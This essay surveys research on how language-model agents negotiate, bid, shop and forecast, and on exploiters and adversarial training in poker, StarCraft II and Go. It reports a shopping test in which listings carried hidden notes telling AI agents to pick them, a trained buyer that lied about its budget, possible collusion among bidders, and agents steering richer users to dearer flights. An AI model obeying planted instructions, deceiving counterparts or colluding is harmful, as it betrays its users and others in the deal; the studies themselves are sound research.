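A language model may also lose to a much simpler program. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers haggle with several carriers at once. A matching procedure then pairs shippers with carriers, and can discard a deal if one side has found a better partner. An agent therefore has to get a good price and be a partner that someone else wants.

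The researchers tested nine language models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), for 40 simulated days in each role. Three simpler programs worked on the same side of the market:

- A rule-based program followed a fixed schedule of concessions.
- An optimizer estimated how likely the other side was to accept each price, and made the offer with the best expected result.
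- An imitator had learned to copy the optimizer's offers.

The language models earned significantly less than the optimizer or the imitator in 32 of 36 comparisons and never earned significantly more. They did somewhat better against the rule-based program, with ten losses, four wins and four unclear results.

The agents lost for different reasons, none of which required inconsistent preferences. As a carrier, Llama 3.1 8B made a deal every day but conceded so much that it earned an average of $113 less than the standard price for the route. DeepSeek-R1 70B made a deal on only 2.5 percent of days, because it usually took longer than the allowed 90 seconds to answer on the researchers' computer. A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 lost one deal because it tried three times to accept an offer in a format the rules didn't allow.

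DeepSeek-R1 70B almost never carried anything, but it still counted as one of the four winners against the rule-based program, because a day without a deal scored zero and the rule-based carrier lost an average of $61 a day. A developer who kept whichever of the two lost less money would have chosen DeepSeek-R1 70B.

The strongest language model, Llama 3.3 70B, earned $1,264 a day as a shipper, compared with $1,163 for the best of the three programs, although the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that not all language models fail as the others did. All nine were open models that could run on a single workstation, well behind the leading commercial systems, and the researchers tried only one prompt. The researchers work for a company that develops freight negotiation software.

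### What training rewards

Losing did not change any of the agents in these contests. But losses can change a model during training, and *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) studies what a model learns from them.

Their agents haggled over a single item for up to ten rounds. The buyer had a secret maximum price and the seller a secret minimum. The researchers first ran 15,000 negotiations among five existing models, including GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3. The best seller opened far above its minimum and then came down gradually, which got it the largest share of the gains and the most deals. The buyer that conceded most readily got the smallest share and the fewest deals, because raising its offer quickly revealed how much it was willing to pay.

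In a third of the negotiations, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal would have made at least one side worse off. Buyers broke their own limit in at most 0.4 percent of these cases, and sellers in at most 2.3 percent. The agents' instructions required them to calculate their payoff before deciding, which may be why they made so few of these mistakes.

The researchers then trained two smaller models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. The models first learned to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but made them close fewer deals. They then practiced against a stronger model, with rewards based on the results. This led them to close more deals, but they lost some of the increase in their share.

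Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which didn't distinguish between walking away from a bad deal and accepting one. Suppose a buyer's maximum is $80 and the seller won't accept less than $90. The buyer should walk away, but the reward gave it no reason to prefer that to paying $90. Staying within its own limit is about the simplest kind of consistency a buyer could have, and the training didn't specifically encourage it. The researchers suggest adding an explicit penalty for deals that break the limit.

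Two programs in the freight study that learned by trial and error had a similar problem. The first had practiced in negotiations with no rivals. As a carrier, it found a partner 62 percent of the time when the market was balanced, but only 16 percent of the time when shippers were scarce and carriers had to compete for them. The second had practiced alongside rivals and found a partner more than 91 percent of the time as a carrier in every market, but it earned little from these deals. As a shipper, it opened by offering about 94 percent of the most it was allowed to pay, and the other side accepted immediately.

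De Avila-Armenta and colleagues trace this to an input meant to show how the program's other negotiations were going. The input never changed during training, so the program never learned to use it. The program had learned from losing to rivals how to get chosen, but not how to avoid overpaying.

### Sealed bids

The best bid in an auction depends on the rules. In both first-price and second-price sealed-bid auctions, each bidder submits one secret bid and the highest bidder wins. The winner pays their own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

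Suppose three people bid for an item. Each knows what it is worth to them, and knows that the others' values are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $49. Theory recommends that they bid their full value in a second-price auction and two thirds of it in a first-price auction:

| Bidder | Value | First-price bid | Second-price bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 | $20 | $30 |
| B | $24 | $16 | $24 |
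| C | $15 | $10 | $15 |

Bidder A wins either way. She pays $20 in the first-price auction and $24 in the second-price auction, so she gains $10 or $6.

In the second-price auction, A's bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. The item is worth $30 to her, and no bid can do better than $30, whatever the others bid. If she bid $25 and the highest other bid was $28, she would miss the chance to buy the item for $28. If she bid $35 and the highest other bid was $32, she would pay $2 more than the item is worth to her.

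In the first-price auction, a bid of $30 would gain her nothing even if she won. If the others bid two thirds of their values, a bid of *b* wins when both of their values are below 1.5*b*. Her expected gain is therefore

(30 − b) × (1.5b / 49)²

This comes to $3.16 for a bid of $15, $3.75 for a bid of $20 and $2.93 for a bid of $25. To find the best bid, she has to predict fairly well what the others will do, so she can lose through poor information even if she reasons perfectly. Early language models may have had trouble with this kind of prediction. In *Automated Social Science* (2024), a model did poorly when asked to predict the final prices of simulated auctions.

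A may have bid $25 in the second-price auction because she misunderstood the rules, so her mistake doesn't show that her preferences are inconsistent. Comparing behavior in two versions of the same auction is a better test of consistency. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes experiments in which three language models bid for an item, with values from $0 to $49. One version is the second-price sealed-bid auction. In the other, the price rises step by step and each bidder chooses whether to stay in. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out.

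The two versions give the same result if everyone follows the theory. A bidder who values the item at $30 should bid $30 in one and stay in until the price reaches $30 in the other. If an agent behaves differently in the two versions, its choice depends on how the problem is presented, which Ramsey called absurd.

The study's subtitle, "Simple Mechanism Interfaces Steer LLM Agents", suggests that presentation affects what the models do. The title of *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) suggests that people may be affected in similar ways. But a difference between the versions could also come from confusion. A bidder facing a rising price only has to check whether the item still costs less than it is worth, while one submitting a sealed bid has to work out why bidding less won't lower the price it pays.

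Bidders may not learn much from their mistakes because many go unpunished, like the $8 bid for a $6 item in an earlier section. If A always bid $25 in the second-price auction and the others bid their full values, her mistake would matter in only about 11 percent of auctions and cost her an average of 28 cents per auction. Bidding $25 in the first-price auction would cost her more, about 82 cents on average. But she would win 59 percent of the time instead of 37 percent, so she might think she was doing well.

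In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), the bidders could learn from past results because they received data from earlier auctions and notes written by previous copies of themselves. Their instructions were to try many strategies, including risky ones, before settling on one. One version of the instructions added that lower bids mean lower payments, and another that higher bids are more likely to win. Both statements are true in a first-price auction, so a coherent bidder that already understood the rules would bid the same after reading either.

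Even agents that learn from their results may not learn to be more consistent. Bidders may instead learn that they all earn more when everyone bids low, and so profit at the seller's expense.

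## How are language-model agents exploited, and is incoherence the cause?

Most of the losses in the last section came from ordinary trading. Researchers have also tested language-model agents against listings and sellers designed to take advantage of them. An agent can lose in these tests because it is incoherent, meaning that its choices contradict one another. It can also lose without being incoherent, because it believes something false, bargains weakly, or obeys instructions that someone planted in the text it reads.

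### A $6 candle

In November 2026, Slobodan Manić of the online publication No Hacks had nine models make 6,156 simulated shopping trips for Christmas presents, which he describes in Search Engine Journal. On 3,240 of the trips, the models chose from ten listings, one of which was a fake bargain with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews, priced at a fifth to a quarter of what the others cost. One fake was a $6 candle, listed with candles at $24 to $40. On the other 2,916 trips, the models chose from only the nine other listings.

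When the fake was on offer, the models bought it 37 percent of the time. Each company's top model did better than its cheaper ones:

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top model | 0% | 16% | 22% |
| Middle model | 57% | 50% | 48% |
| Fast model | 60% | 42% | 39% |

Most of these purchases look like the result of a false belief, because the $6 candle would have been an excellent buy if the listing had been accurate. The models bought the fake on 19 percent of trips when the request included no preference, but on 53 percent when it was for the best value. Even a perfectly coherent shopper that believed every listing would have bought the fake every time someone asked for the best value, though being more suspicious of listings would have helped it.

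The models wrote that a deal looked suspicious in 315 cases, and in 137 of those they bought the fake anyway. Buying despite suspicion may still be consistent. Suppose a genuine candle is worth $40 to the user and the cheapest ordinary one costs $24, a gain of $16. The suspicious $6 candle gains the user $34 if it is genuine and loses $6 if it is fake. A shopper who is more than 55 percent confident that it is genuine does better on average by buying it.

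The models' failure to ask questions is harder to defend. They could have asked the user before buying, but they did so only ten times across those 315 doubts, and all ten questions were about the size of some slippers.

Inconsistency may explain a small part of the result. The models bought the fake 65 percent of the time when it came first in the list and 34 percent of the time when it came later. At the lower rate, they would have bought about 99 fewer of the 1,202 fakes they bought, a drop of 8 percent. But an agent might reasonably expect a shop to list the best match first, and the seller would still have needed a false listing to profit.

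Planted instructions hardly worked at all. On every trip, one listing carried a hidden note telling AI agents to choose it. It won 14 times, always with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whereas a shopper choosing at random would have picked it about 648 times. (Some older models in Microsoft's simulated marketplace often obeyed such notes.)

This is one practitioner's study, with made-up shops and no real payments. Manić ran the models directly rather than through the companies' apps, which may add their own checks. *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026), a Russian news report on the test, rightly warns that the test doesn't show how often real agents accept fake discounts.

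Real chatbots sometimes send people to risky shopping websites. Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns* describes a study of 6,795 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Nearly 9 percent mentioned a risky website, and more than half of those answers recommended it. The company behind the study, Podqi, sells protection against counterfeiters, so it has an interest in finding them. About half of the sites it flagged were inactive rather than fraudulent.

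### When looking costs money

A seller can also gain by making information hard to get. Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* reports on a working paper by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University, in which eight models chose between coffees of different package sizes and had to request each piece of information separately. When the goal was vague and requests were free, the models chose the lowest price per unit of weight in 89 percent of sessions. When each request cost a simulated $10, they did so in only 29 percent, often because they never requested the weight.

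Spending $10 to find slightly cheaper coffee is rarely worthwhile, so a coherent agent might also have stopped looking. The seller of the worse package profits from what the agent doesn't know, just as a hotel profits from guests who never think about parking. A clearer request protected the models even when information wasn't free. When the instruction asked for the lowest price per weight, they found that package in 83 percent of the costly sessions.

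### Sellers who beg, insult and refuse

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested buyers against difficult sellers before and after reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a score for each attempt and gradually changes to score higher. The buyer was a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model, and it practiced against another copy of the same model playing an ordinary seller.

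If the two sides made a deal, the buyer's reward was

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget, C is the seller's cost and P is the price. With a budget of $50, a cost of $30 and a price of $35, the reward is 15/20, or 0.75. Walking away earned zero. If the buyer offered more than its budget, the negotiation ended and it received −1.

The researchers then tested the buyer on new products and told the seller how to behave. A begging seller pleaded desperately for more money, an insulting one used threats and harsh language, and an unyielding one refused nearly every offer. The buyer had met none of them in training. These were the average rewards, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (using a high level of reasoning) for comparison:

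| Seller | Qwen3 before training | Qwen3 after training | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Begging | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Insulting | −0.16 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Unyielding | −0.37 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the general-purpose models' poor results against the begging seller to "artificial empathy". But GPT-5.4 did almost as badly against the ordinary seller, so the begging itself can't have hurt its results much. Insults and stubbornness hurt every buyer's results much more.

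These are mostly bargaining failures. In one negotiation over a product with a list price of $70, the untrained buyer had a budget of $56 and opened at $50. The seller asked for $60, and the buyer went straight to $56. The trained buyer opened at $10 and got the same product for $30 by falsely claiming that it could go no higher, when it had $26 left in its budget. Training had made the buyer harder to exploit and also better at exploiting sellers, in the broad sense of the word.

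The buyer came closest to an inconsistent choice when it offered more than its own budget. The untrained model did this in 10 percent of negotiations and the trained model in 0.1 percent. The improvement came within the first few rounds of training, thanks to a penalty like the one Bergemann and colleagues recommended in their study of haggling. The buyer learned this without an exploiter, because the training program penalized every offer above the budget even though no seller ever collected on one.

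### Knowing what the other side wants

An exploiter has to discover another agent's preferences and then work out which offers would let it profit from them. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can take the second step.

Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, color and warranty. The researchers randomly chose how much weight each copy gave each term. In some negotiations, one or both copies received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement and scored every deal from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal).

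Giving the seller the buyer's priorities raised the buyer's average score from 0.65 to 0.72. The seller's average fell from 0.45 to 0.40, although a drop that small could be due to chance. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal also rose, from 13 to 22 percent.

The agents understood the information. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70 percent of what informed buyers wrote about the seller's main priorities was correct, and informed sellers also did better than uninformed ones. But the sellers mostly used their knowledge to accommodate the buyers, giving up the car model or interior they preferred without getting a noticeably higher price for it. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

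Requiring the agents to name something they wanted in return for each concession didn't help either. Among informed agents, it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 percent and didn't bring the remaining deals any closer to the best possible ones.

Agents like these would probably make poor exploiters. They were given the other side's priorities and still couldn't use them, whereas a money pump requires finding an inconsistency and then planning several offers around it. Training could change this. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained earned 0.41 against GPT-5.4 as the seller, more than twice what GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer against the same seller.

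### Dearer flights for richer users

An agent can also cost its user money when nobody is trying to exploit it. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to the profiles or email of 32 invented users. The users all made the same requests, such as finding a flight to a meeting in Chicago, and each agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. Eight models recommended more expensive options to richer users in every area where the researchers had reliable results. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for health insurance.

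Recommending different flights to different people isn't inconsistent, and the richer users might have preferred the more comfortable seats. The price difference is harder to excuse when users ask for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was about $20.

Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the agents may take "cheapest" to mean cheap for someone with that much money. If so, the agent has a false belief about what its user wants and may be acting on it consistently. Stating a maximum price brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hiding the user's finances also largely removed the gap, but hiding other facts, such as the user's job, did not and sometimes widened it.

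The experiment had no adversary, although Priyanshu and colleagues call this "adversarial delegation". An airline would profit from such an agent without knowing anything about its preferences.

### Betting against a forecaster

None of these tests set out to measure consistency. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, did so by calculating how much an arbitrageur could make from a model's contradictory forecasts. They treated each forecast as a price in a market with a $1 subsidy. If a model gives a claim the probability *p* and its denial the probability *q*, the guaranteed profit in dollars is

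V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. If they are 0.5 and 0.6, it is about one cent, which the researchers chose as the threshold for a failure.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on 58 percent of such pairs taken from forecasting websites. The average profit was about seven cents, the same amount an arbitrageur could make from a forecaster that gave a claim 50 percent and its denial 75 percent.

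An agent that bet at these prices would be open to a Dutch book, which is exploitation in the narrow sense. But nobody placed the bets, so the experiment shows only that o1-mini was exploitable. The model also answered each question separately, so it could not check its answers for conflicts.

Paleka and colleagues tried to correct another model, GPT-4o mini, by asking it related questions and adjusting the answers until an arbitrageur could no longer profit from them. It became more consistent on the kinds of question they corrected, but not reliably on other kinds, and its forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate. A forecaster can pass several of the consistency tests by answering 50 percent to everything. The people who stopped overpricing long shots after losing money to an experimenter may likewise have learned to avoid only that mistake.

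### Circles and coin flips

Language models also have circular preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models to compare every pair of items in four lists of 50, covering jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. In the dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

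Random error around a single ranking can't explain such results. If it could, a model that picked A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time would pick A over C at least 70 percent of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the question's wording and the order of the options fixed. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses one of them for each answer. The model would then resemble the company board on which Alice, Bob and Carol each had consistent preferences but their combined votes formed a cycle.

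A trader could profit from such a model without knowing why it was inconsistent. Suppose the model answers each offer by picking one of the three directors' rankings at random. It then has a two-in-three chance of accepting any swap that the majority favors, so a trader who offers 1,000 such swaps at a cent each makes about $6.67. The fruit trader's customer, whose preferences always ran in the same circle, would have paid $10 for 1,000 swaps.

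The trader can also profit from a model whose preferences vary between answers, even if they don't form a circle. Suppose it prefers A to B in 60 percent of its answers and B to A in the rest. If he keeps offering whichever one it doesn't have, at one cent a swap, it will accept 48 percent of the offers on average and pay him $4.80 per 1,000 offers.

Models that choose more consistently would lose less. In Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog*, Claude Opus 5 chose the same coffee from a list of 20 products 48 times out of 50. A model that chose between A and B that consistently would pay the trader only about 77 cents. All these figures assume that the agent forgets its earlier trades and that a cent doesn't affect its choice. An agent with a record of its purchases could notice what was happening and stop.

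*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes something close to a money-pump test. The experimenter asks a language model which of two resources in a game it prefers, repeats this for every pair, and looks for cycles in the answers. The experimenter then asks whether the model would change its preferences to remove each cycle. This tests whether a model would become coherent through reflection, without losing anything. But saying yes has no consequences for the model, and it might still accept the next bad trade.

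An agent's real purchases could provide a better test. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) measures how much money an arbitrageur could take from a buyer, using only a record of prices and the buyer's choices. In one of its examples (with fruit added here), apples cost $2 on both days. On the first day, pears cost $1 and quinces $4, and the buyer gets an apple, a pear and two quinces for $11. On the second day, pears cost $3 and quinces $1, and the buyer gets an apple, two pears and a quince for $9.

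Each time, the other basket was cheaper, at $8 on the first day and $7 on the second. An arbitrageur who bought each basket on the day it was cheap and sold it to the buyer on the day it was expensive would make $5. The same calculation would work on a shopping agent's order history.

How a seller describes a deal may also matter. In the second-price auctions in *Engineering Simplicity*, models bid on average $2.67 less than the item was worth to them, but $3.44 less when the instructions described every outcome as a loss from a starting sum. A seller who avoided that description could get higher bids without deceiving anyone, which would be exploitation in the narrow sense.

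### Do stronger models contradict themselves less?

The evidence is mixed. Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones were generally more accurate, although this varied a lot by question type. The forecasters were models from 2024, and newer ones may fail less often.

*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten models from Meta's Llama family and found only a few cases of circular preferences, all in versions with extra training for conversation or following instructions. The training that makes a model more useful may therefore also make it less consistent.

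Newer and larger models don't improve uniformly either. Chawla and colleagues needed about three rankings to explain Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about city populations, but only about one for the newer Qwen 3.6 35B. For Gemma 4 31B, they needed one ranking to explain its answers about moral dilemmas, down from two for Gemma 3 12B, but three for jokes, up from one.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models make coherent choices about the economic content of investments, but often value two identical portfolios differently when the labels or positions change. A more capable model doesn't necessarily protect the user better. In the flight requests, the gap between rich and poor users was $13 for GPT-5 nano, $74 for GPT-5 mini and $107 for the full GPT-5.

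### How much of this is exploitation in the narrow sense?

The failures sort as follows:

| Failure | Main cause | Did anyone profit from inconsistency alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a fake bargain | False belief, with some effect of list order | No, the seller needed a false listing |
| Recommending a scam shop | False belief | No |
| Missing the better unit price | False belief, from missing information | No |
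| Choosing the listing with a hidden note | Planted instructions | No |
| Losing to difficult sellers | Weak bargaining | No |
| Offering more than the budget | Inconsistent choice | No, the offer ended the negotiation |
| Conceding car terms for nothing | Weak bargaining | No |
| Dearer flights for richer users | False belief about the user | No, nobody was trying to |
| Contradictory forecasts | Inconsistent choice | No, nobody placed the bets |
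| Circular preferences | Inconsistent choice | No, nobody offered the trades |

None of the losses to an actual counterparty therefore clearly falls under the narrow sense. The closest case is the 8 percent of fake purchases that depended on list order, but those also required deception. However, researchers didn't design the hostile sellers and listings to exploit inconsistencies, and the studies that measured inconsistencies didn't include a trader who tried to profit from them. The models' answers contain enough contradictions for a patient trader to profit, at least if the agent has no memory.

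Someone trying to exploit an agent may have better options than a money pump. A seller who gets an agent to buy a worthless candle makes almost $6 from one false listing and doesn't need to know anything about the agent's preferences. A money pump that earns a cent per swap would need about 600 successful trades to make as much.

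## What does training against dedicated exploiters do to a game-playing program?

In games, researchers have built exploiters that learn from their opponents, unlike the hostile sellers in the last section. Such an exploiter plays another program thousands of times and keeps whatever works, so it can find weaknesses that the program's designers didn't know about. Researchers use these exploiters to measure how vulnerable a program is and to train it to be less vulnerable.

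The theory is clearest for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A strategy is a complete plan for playing, including any random choices. A best response to a strategy is one that earns the most against it. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy earns on average at least a fixed amount, called the value of the game, against any opponent.

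Exploitability is how far a strategy falls below that value when it meets its best response. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the shortfall as

δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

Here π is the strategy, b(π) is the best response to it, v(π, b(π)) is what π earns against that response, and v* is the value of the game. For a pair of strategies, the measure is the average of the two players' shortfalls.

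Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors earns one point, a loss costs one, and a draw is worth nothing. The value of the game is zero, since neither side has an advantage. Now suppose someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. These are the average results per round for opponents who always make the same move:

| Opponent always plays | Opponent's average gain |
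|---|---|
| Paper | ½ − ¼ = 0.25 |
| Rock | ¼ − ¼ = 0 |
| Scissors | ¼ − ½ = −0.25 |

The best response is to always play paper, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.25. Someone who plays each move a third of the time loses nothing on average to any opponent, so their exploitability is zero.

A player can be exploitable in this sense without being incoherent. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who always chooses paper, so it is as exploitable as a player can be. But if it falsely believes that most opponents choose scissors, it is still coherent, because choosing rock maximizes its expected utility given that belief.

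A strategy that nobody can exploit may be poor at exploiting others. Choosing rock, paper or scissors at random with equal odds just breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock. In a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues found that a program very close to equilibrium won only about 30 percent of what it could have taken from a weak opponent.

### Finding a best response in a large game

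A computer has to go through every situation that can arise to calculate an exact best response. This is barely feasible for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit version, which has about 10¹⁶⁰.

Timbers and colleagues approximate the best response by freezing the program they want to test and training a second program, the exploiter, to beat it. Because the frozen program doesn't change, they can train the exploiter with ordinary reinforcement learning. Against a player that moved at random in the small poker game, a neural-network exploiter won about 86 percent of the available profit.

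A trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a program is, because a better exploiter might win more. It can also fail against a program that is beatable. In chess, the researchers' exploiter learned to beat an early version of their program but not later ones, even though the stronger settings of a standard chess engine still beat those later versions easily. They suspect that the exploiter had nothing to learn from because it lost every game at first.

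*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) used a less computationally demanding method called local best response. The exploiter has access to a poker program's strategy but not its cards. At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of cards the program might hold as equally likely. Each time the program acts, the exploiter gives more weight to the pairs with which the program would often take that action. It then calculates the average profit from each possible move, assuming that either the program will fold at once or both players will only match bets until the end, and chooses the move with the highest average.

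For example, suppose a program calls every bet whatever cards it has, and each player has 200 big blinds (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet). The best response is to wait until all the shared cards are dealt and then bet everything whenever winning is more likely than losing. That happens in half of all hands, and the exploiter wins three quarters of those bets, for an average profit of ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34, because it bet everything as soon as the odds were in its favor, and later cards sometimes changed the odds. When Lisý and Bowling had it wait until the last two rounds of betting, it won 49.

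Local best response was then tested on leading programs from an annual computer poker competition. Matches among the top three programs in 2016 were close, with average margins below 0.024 big blinds per hand. Yet local best response won several big blinds per hand from strong entrants, including two of those three. A player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75. The leading programs aimed for equilibrium play in a simplified version of poker and did not try to exploit one another, so their matches had not shown how much an exploiter could win from them.

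### Adding one best response at a time

An exploiter can also train a program. The general method is policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe roughly as follows:

1. Start with a single strategy for each player, such as moving at random.
2. Play every strategy against every other and record the average results in a table.
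3. Use the table to decide how often each player should use each of its strategies.
4. Train a new strategy for each player that does as well as possible against the other player's mixture.
5. Add the new strategies to the collection and return to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the collection contains only "always rock". The best response is "always paper". With those two strategies available, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the next best response is "always scissors". Once the collection contains all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new strategy can beat it on average. A program that responded only to its latest opponent would cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever.

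If step 3 always finds an equilibrium and step 4 always finds an exact best response, the process will reach an equilibrium of the whole two-player game, though it may have to add every possible strategy first. But in a large game, reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a program trained only against equilibrium strategies may not have learned how to play in situations that those strategies never lead to. They therefore keep using every strategy in the collection at least occasionally.

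The method is still developing. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), for instance, language models generate the new strategies.

### AlphaStar's league

The best-known program to have trained against exploiters is AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft II. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of what the other is doing. Each player controls one of three "races", which have different units and buildings. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call the training method a league and relate it to policy-space response oracles. The league differs in giving agents different roles, so they train against different opponents.

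DeepMind (2019) compares training against dedicated exploiters to practicing with friends. A friend who wants to help you improve concentrates on exposing your flaws rather than trying to beat everyone in the world.

All the agents first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. Twelve of them then trained by reinforcement learning for 44 days. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. From time to time, the system added a frozen copy of an agent to the league as a new player, and the league eventually contained almost 900 players.

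- Main agents try to beat everyone. They spend 35 percent of their games on self-play (against current main agents) and 50 percent on past players of all kinds. The remaining 15 percent are against old main agents that they can no longer beat and past main exploiters.
- Main exploiters try to beat only the main agents. One that is losing badly also practices against earlier, easier versions. Once it beats all three main agents in more than 70 percent of games, or runs out of time, the system saves a copy and resets the exploiter to its starting point, so that it can look for a different weakness.
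- League exploiters look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat. The system saves a copy when one of them beats every player in more than 70 percent of games, or after a time limit, and then resets it with a probability of 25 percent.

When a main agent plays past players, it more often faces the ones it struggles to beat. If it beats an opponent with probability *x*, that opponent gets a weight of (1 − x)ᵖ, where *p* controls how strongly the choice favors difficult opponents. If *p* is 2 and the agent beats three opponents 50, 90 and 100 percent of the time, their weights are 0.25, 0.01 and 0, so it plays about 96 percent of these games against the first and none against the third. If opponents were chosen at random, the agent would play a third of its games against an opponent from which it could learn nothing, and it might hardly ever face an exploiter with a rare but effective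 trick.

To see what the exploiters contributed, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller leagues with only one race. Main agents reached a rating of 1,540 without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters in the league, and 1,824 with league exploiters as well. Across the same three setups, a measure of how well the whole league performed against another league's best mixture of players rose from 6 percent to 35 percent and then 62 percent.

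The ratings may somewhat overstate how much the exploiters helped, because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, which gave an advantage to agents that had practiced against league exploiters. The researchers also had 17 separate opponents, each trained without exploiters to follow a particular human plan, such as an early surprise attack. During the full run, the main agents got better against these opponents too, and the main exploiters had more trouble beating the main agents. This is better evidence that the main agents were becoming less exploitable in general.

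Another test compared ways of choosing training opponents. Pure self-play, in which an agent trains only against its current self, produced an agent rated 1,519, close to the 1,540 from mixing self-play with past opponents. But its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46 percent, compared with about 70 percent for the other methods. An agent trained by pure self-play can forget how to beat opponents it used to beat.

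The finished AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of rated human players, but it played them under anonymous accounts, so nobody could study it over many games and prepare a counter-strategy. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this did not test how well it would resist repeated attempts at exploitation. The quality of the exploiters also matters. Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent report that AlphaStar-style exploiters became much better at finding weaknesses when each one trained toward a specified goal.

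### Beating a superhuman Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) ran the missing test in the board game Go, where players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes their outside attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play and is far better than any human.

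Researchers froze KataGo and trained an adversary by having it play repeatedly against early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't inspect its internals. During games, it could make only legal moves.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too soon. Under the computer rules KataGo used, an area doesn't count as a player's territory if enemy stones remain in it, even if those stones are doomed. KataGo passed while such stones remained, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. This adversary won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Timbers and colleagues trained a Go adversary that used a similar trick. They note that human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the game as a win for the adversary's opponent.

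Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The adversary lost its next 1,000 games. So they trained another adversary, which exploited a much more serious flaw. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before.

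This cyclic attack beat the version with the passing rule in all 1,048 games when KataGo didn't search ahead. With more search, KataGo loses less often, but it still loses most games. Search is measured in "visits" that KataGo makes to possible future positions before each move. Against the version without the passing rule, the adversary won 97 percent of games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already superhuman, and 72 percent of 50 games at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move.

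The adversary played Go badly enough that human amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

In the years after KataGo came out in 2019, many enthusiasts and professionals practiced against it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited either flaw before their attack. Their exploiter found a fatal weakness with about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

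### Three defenses

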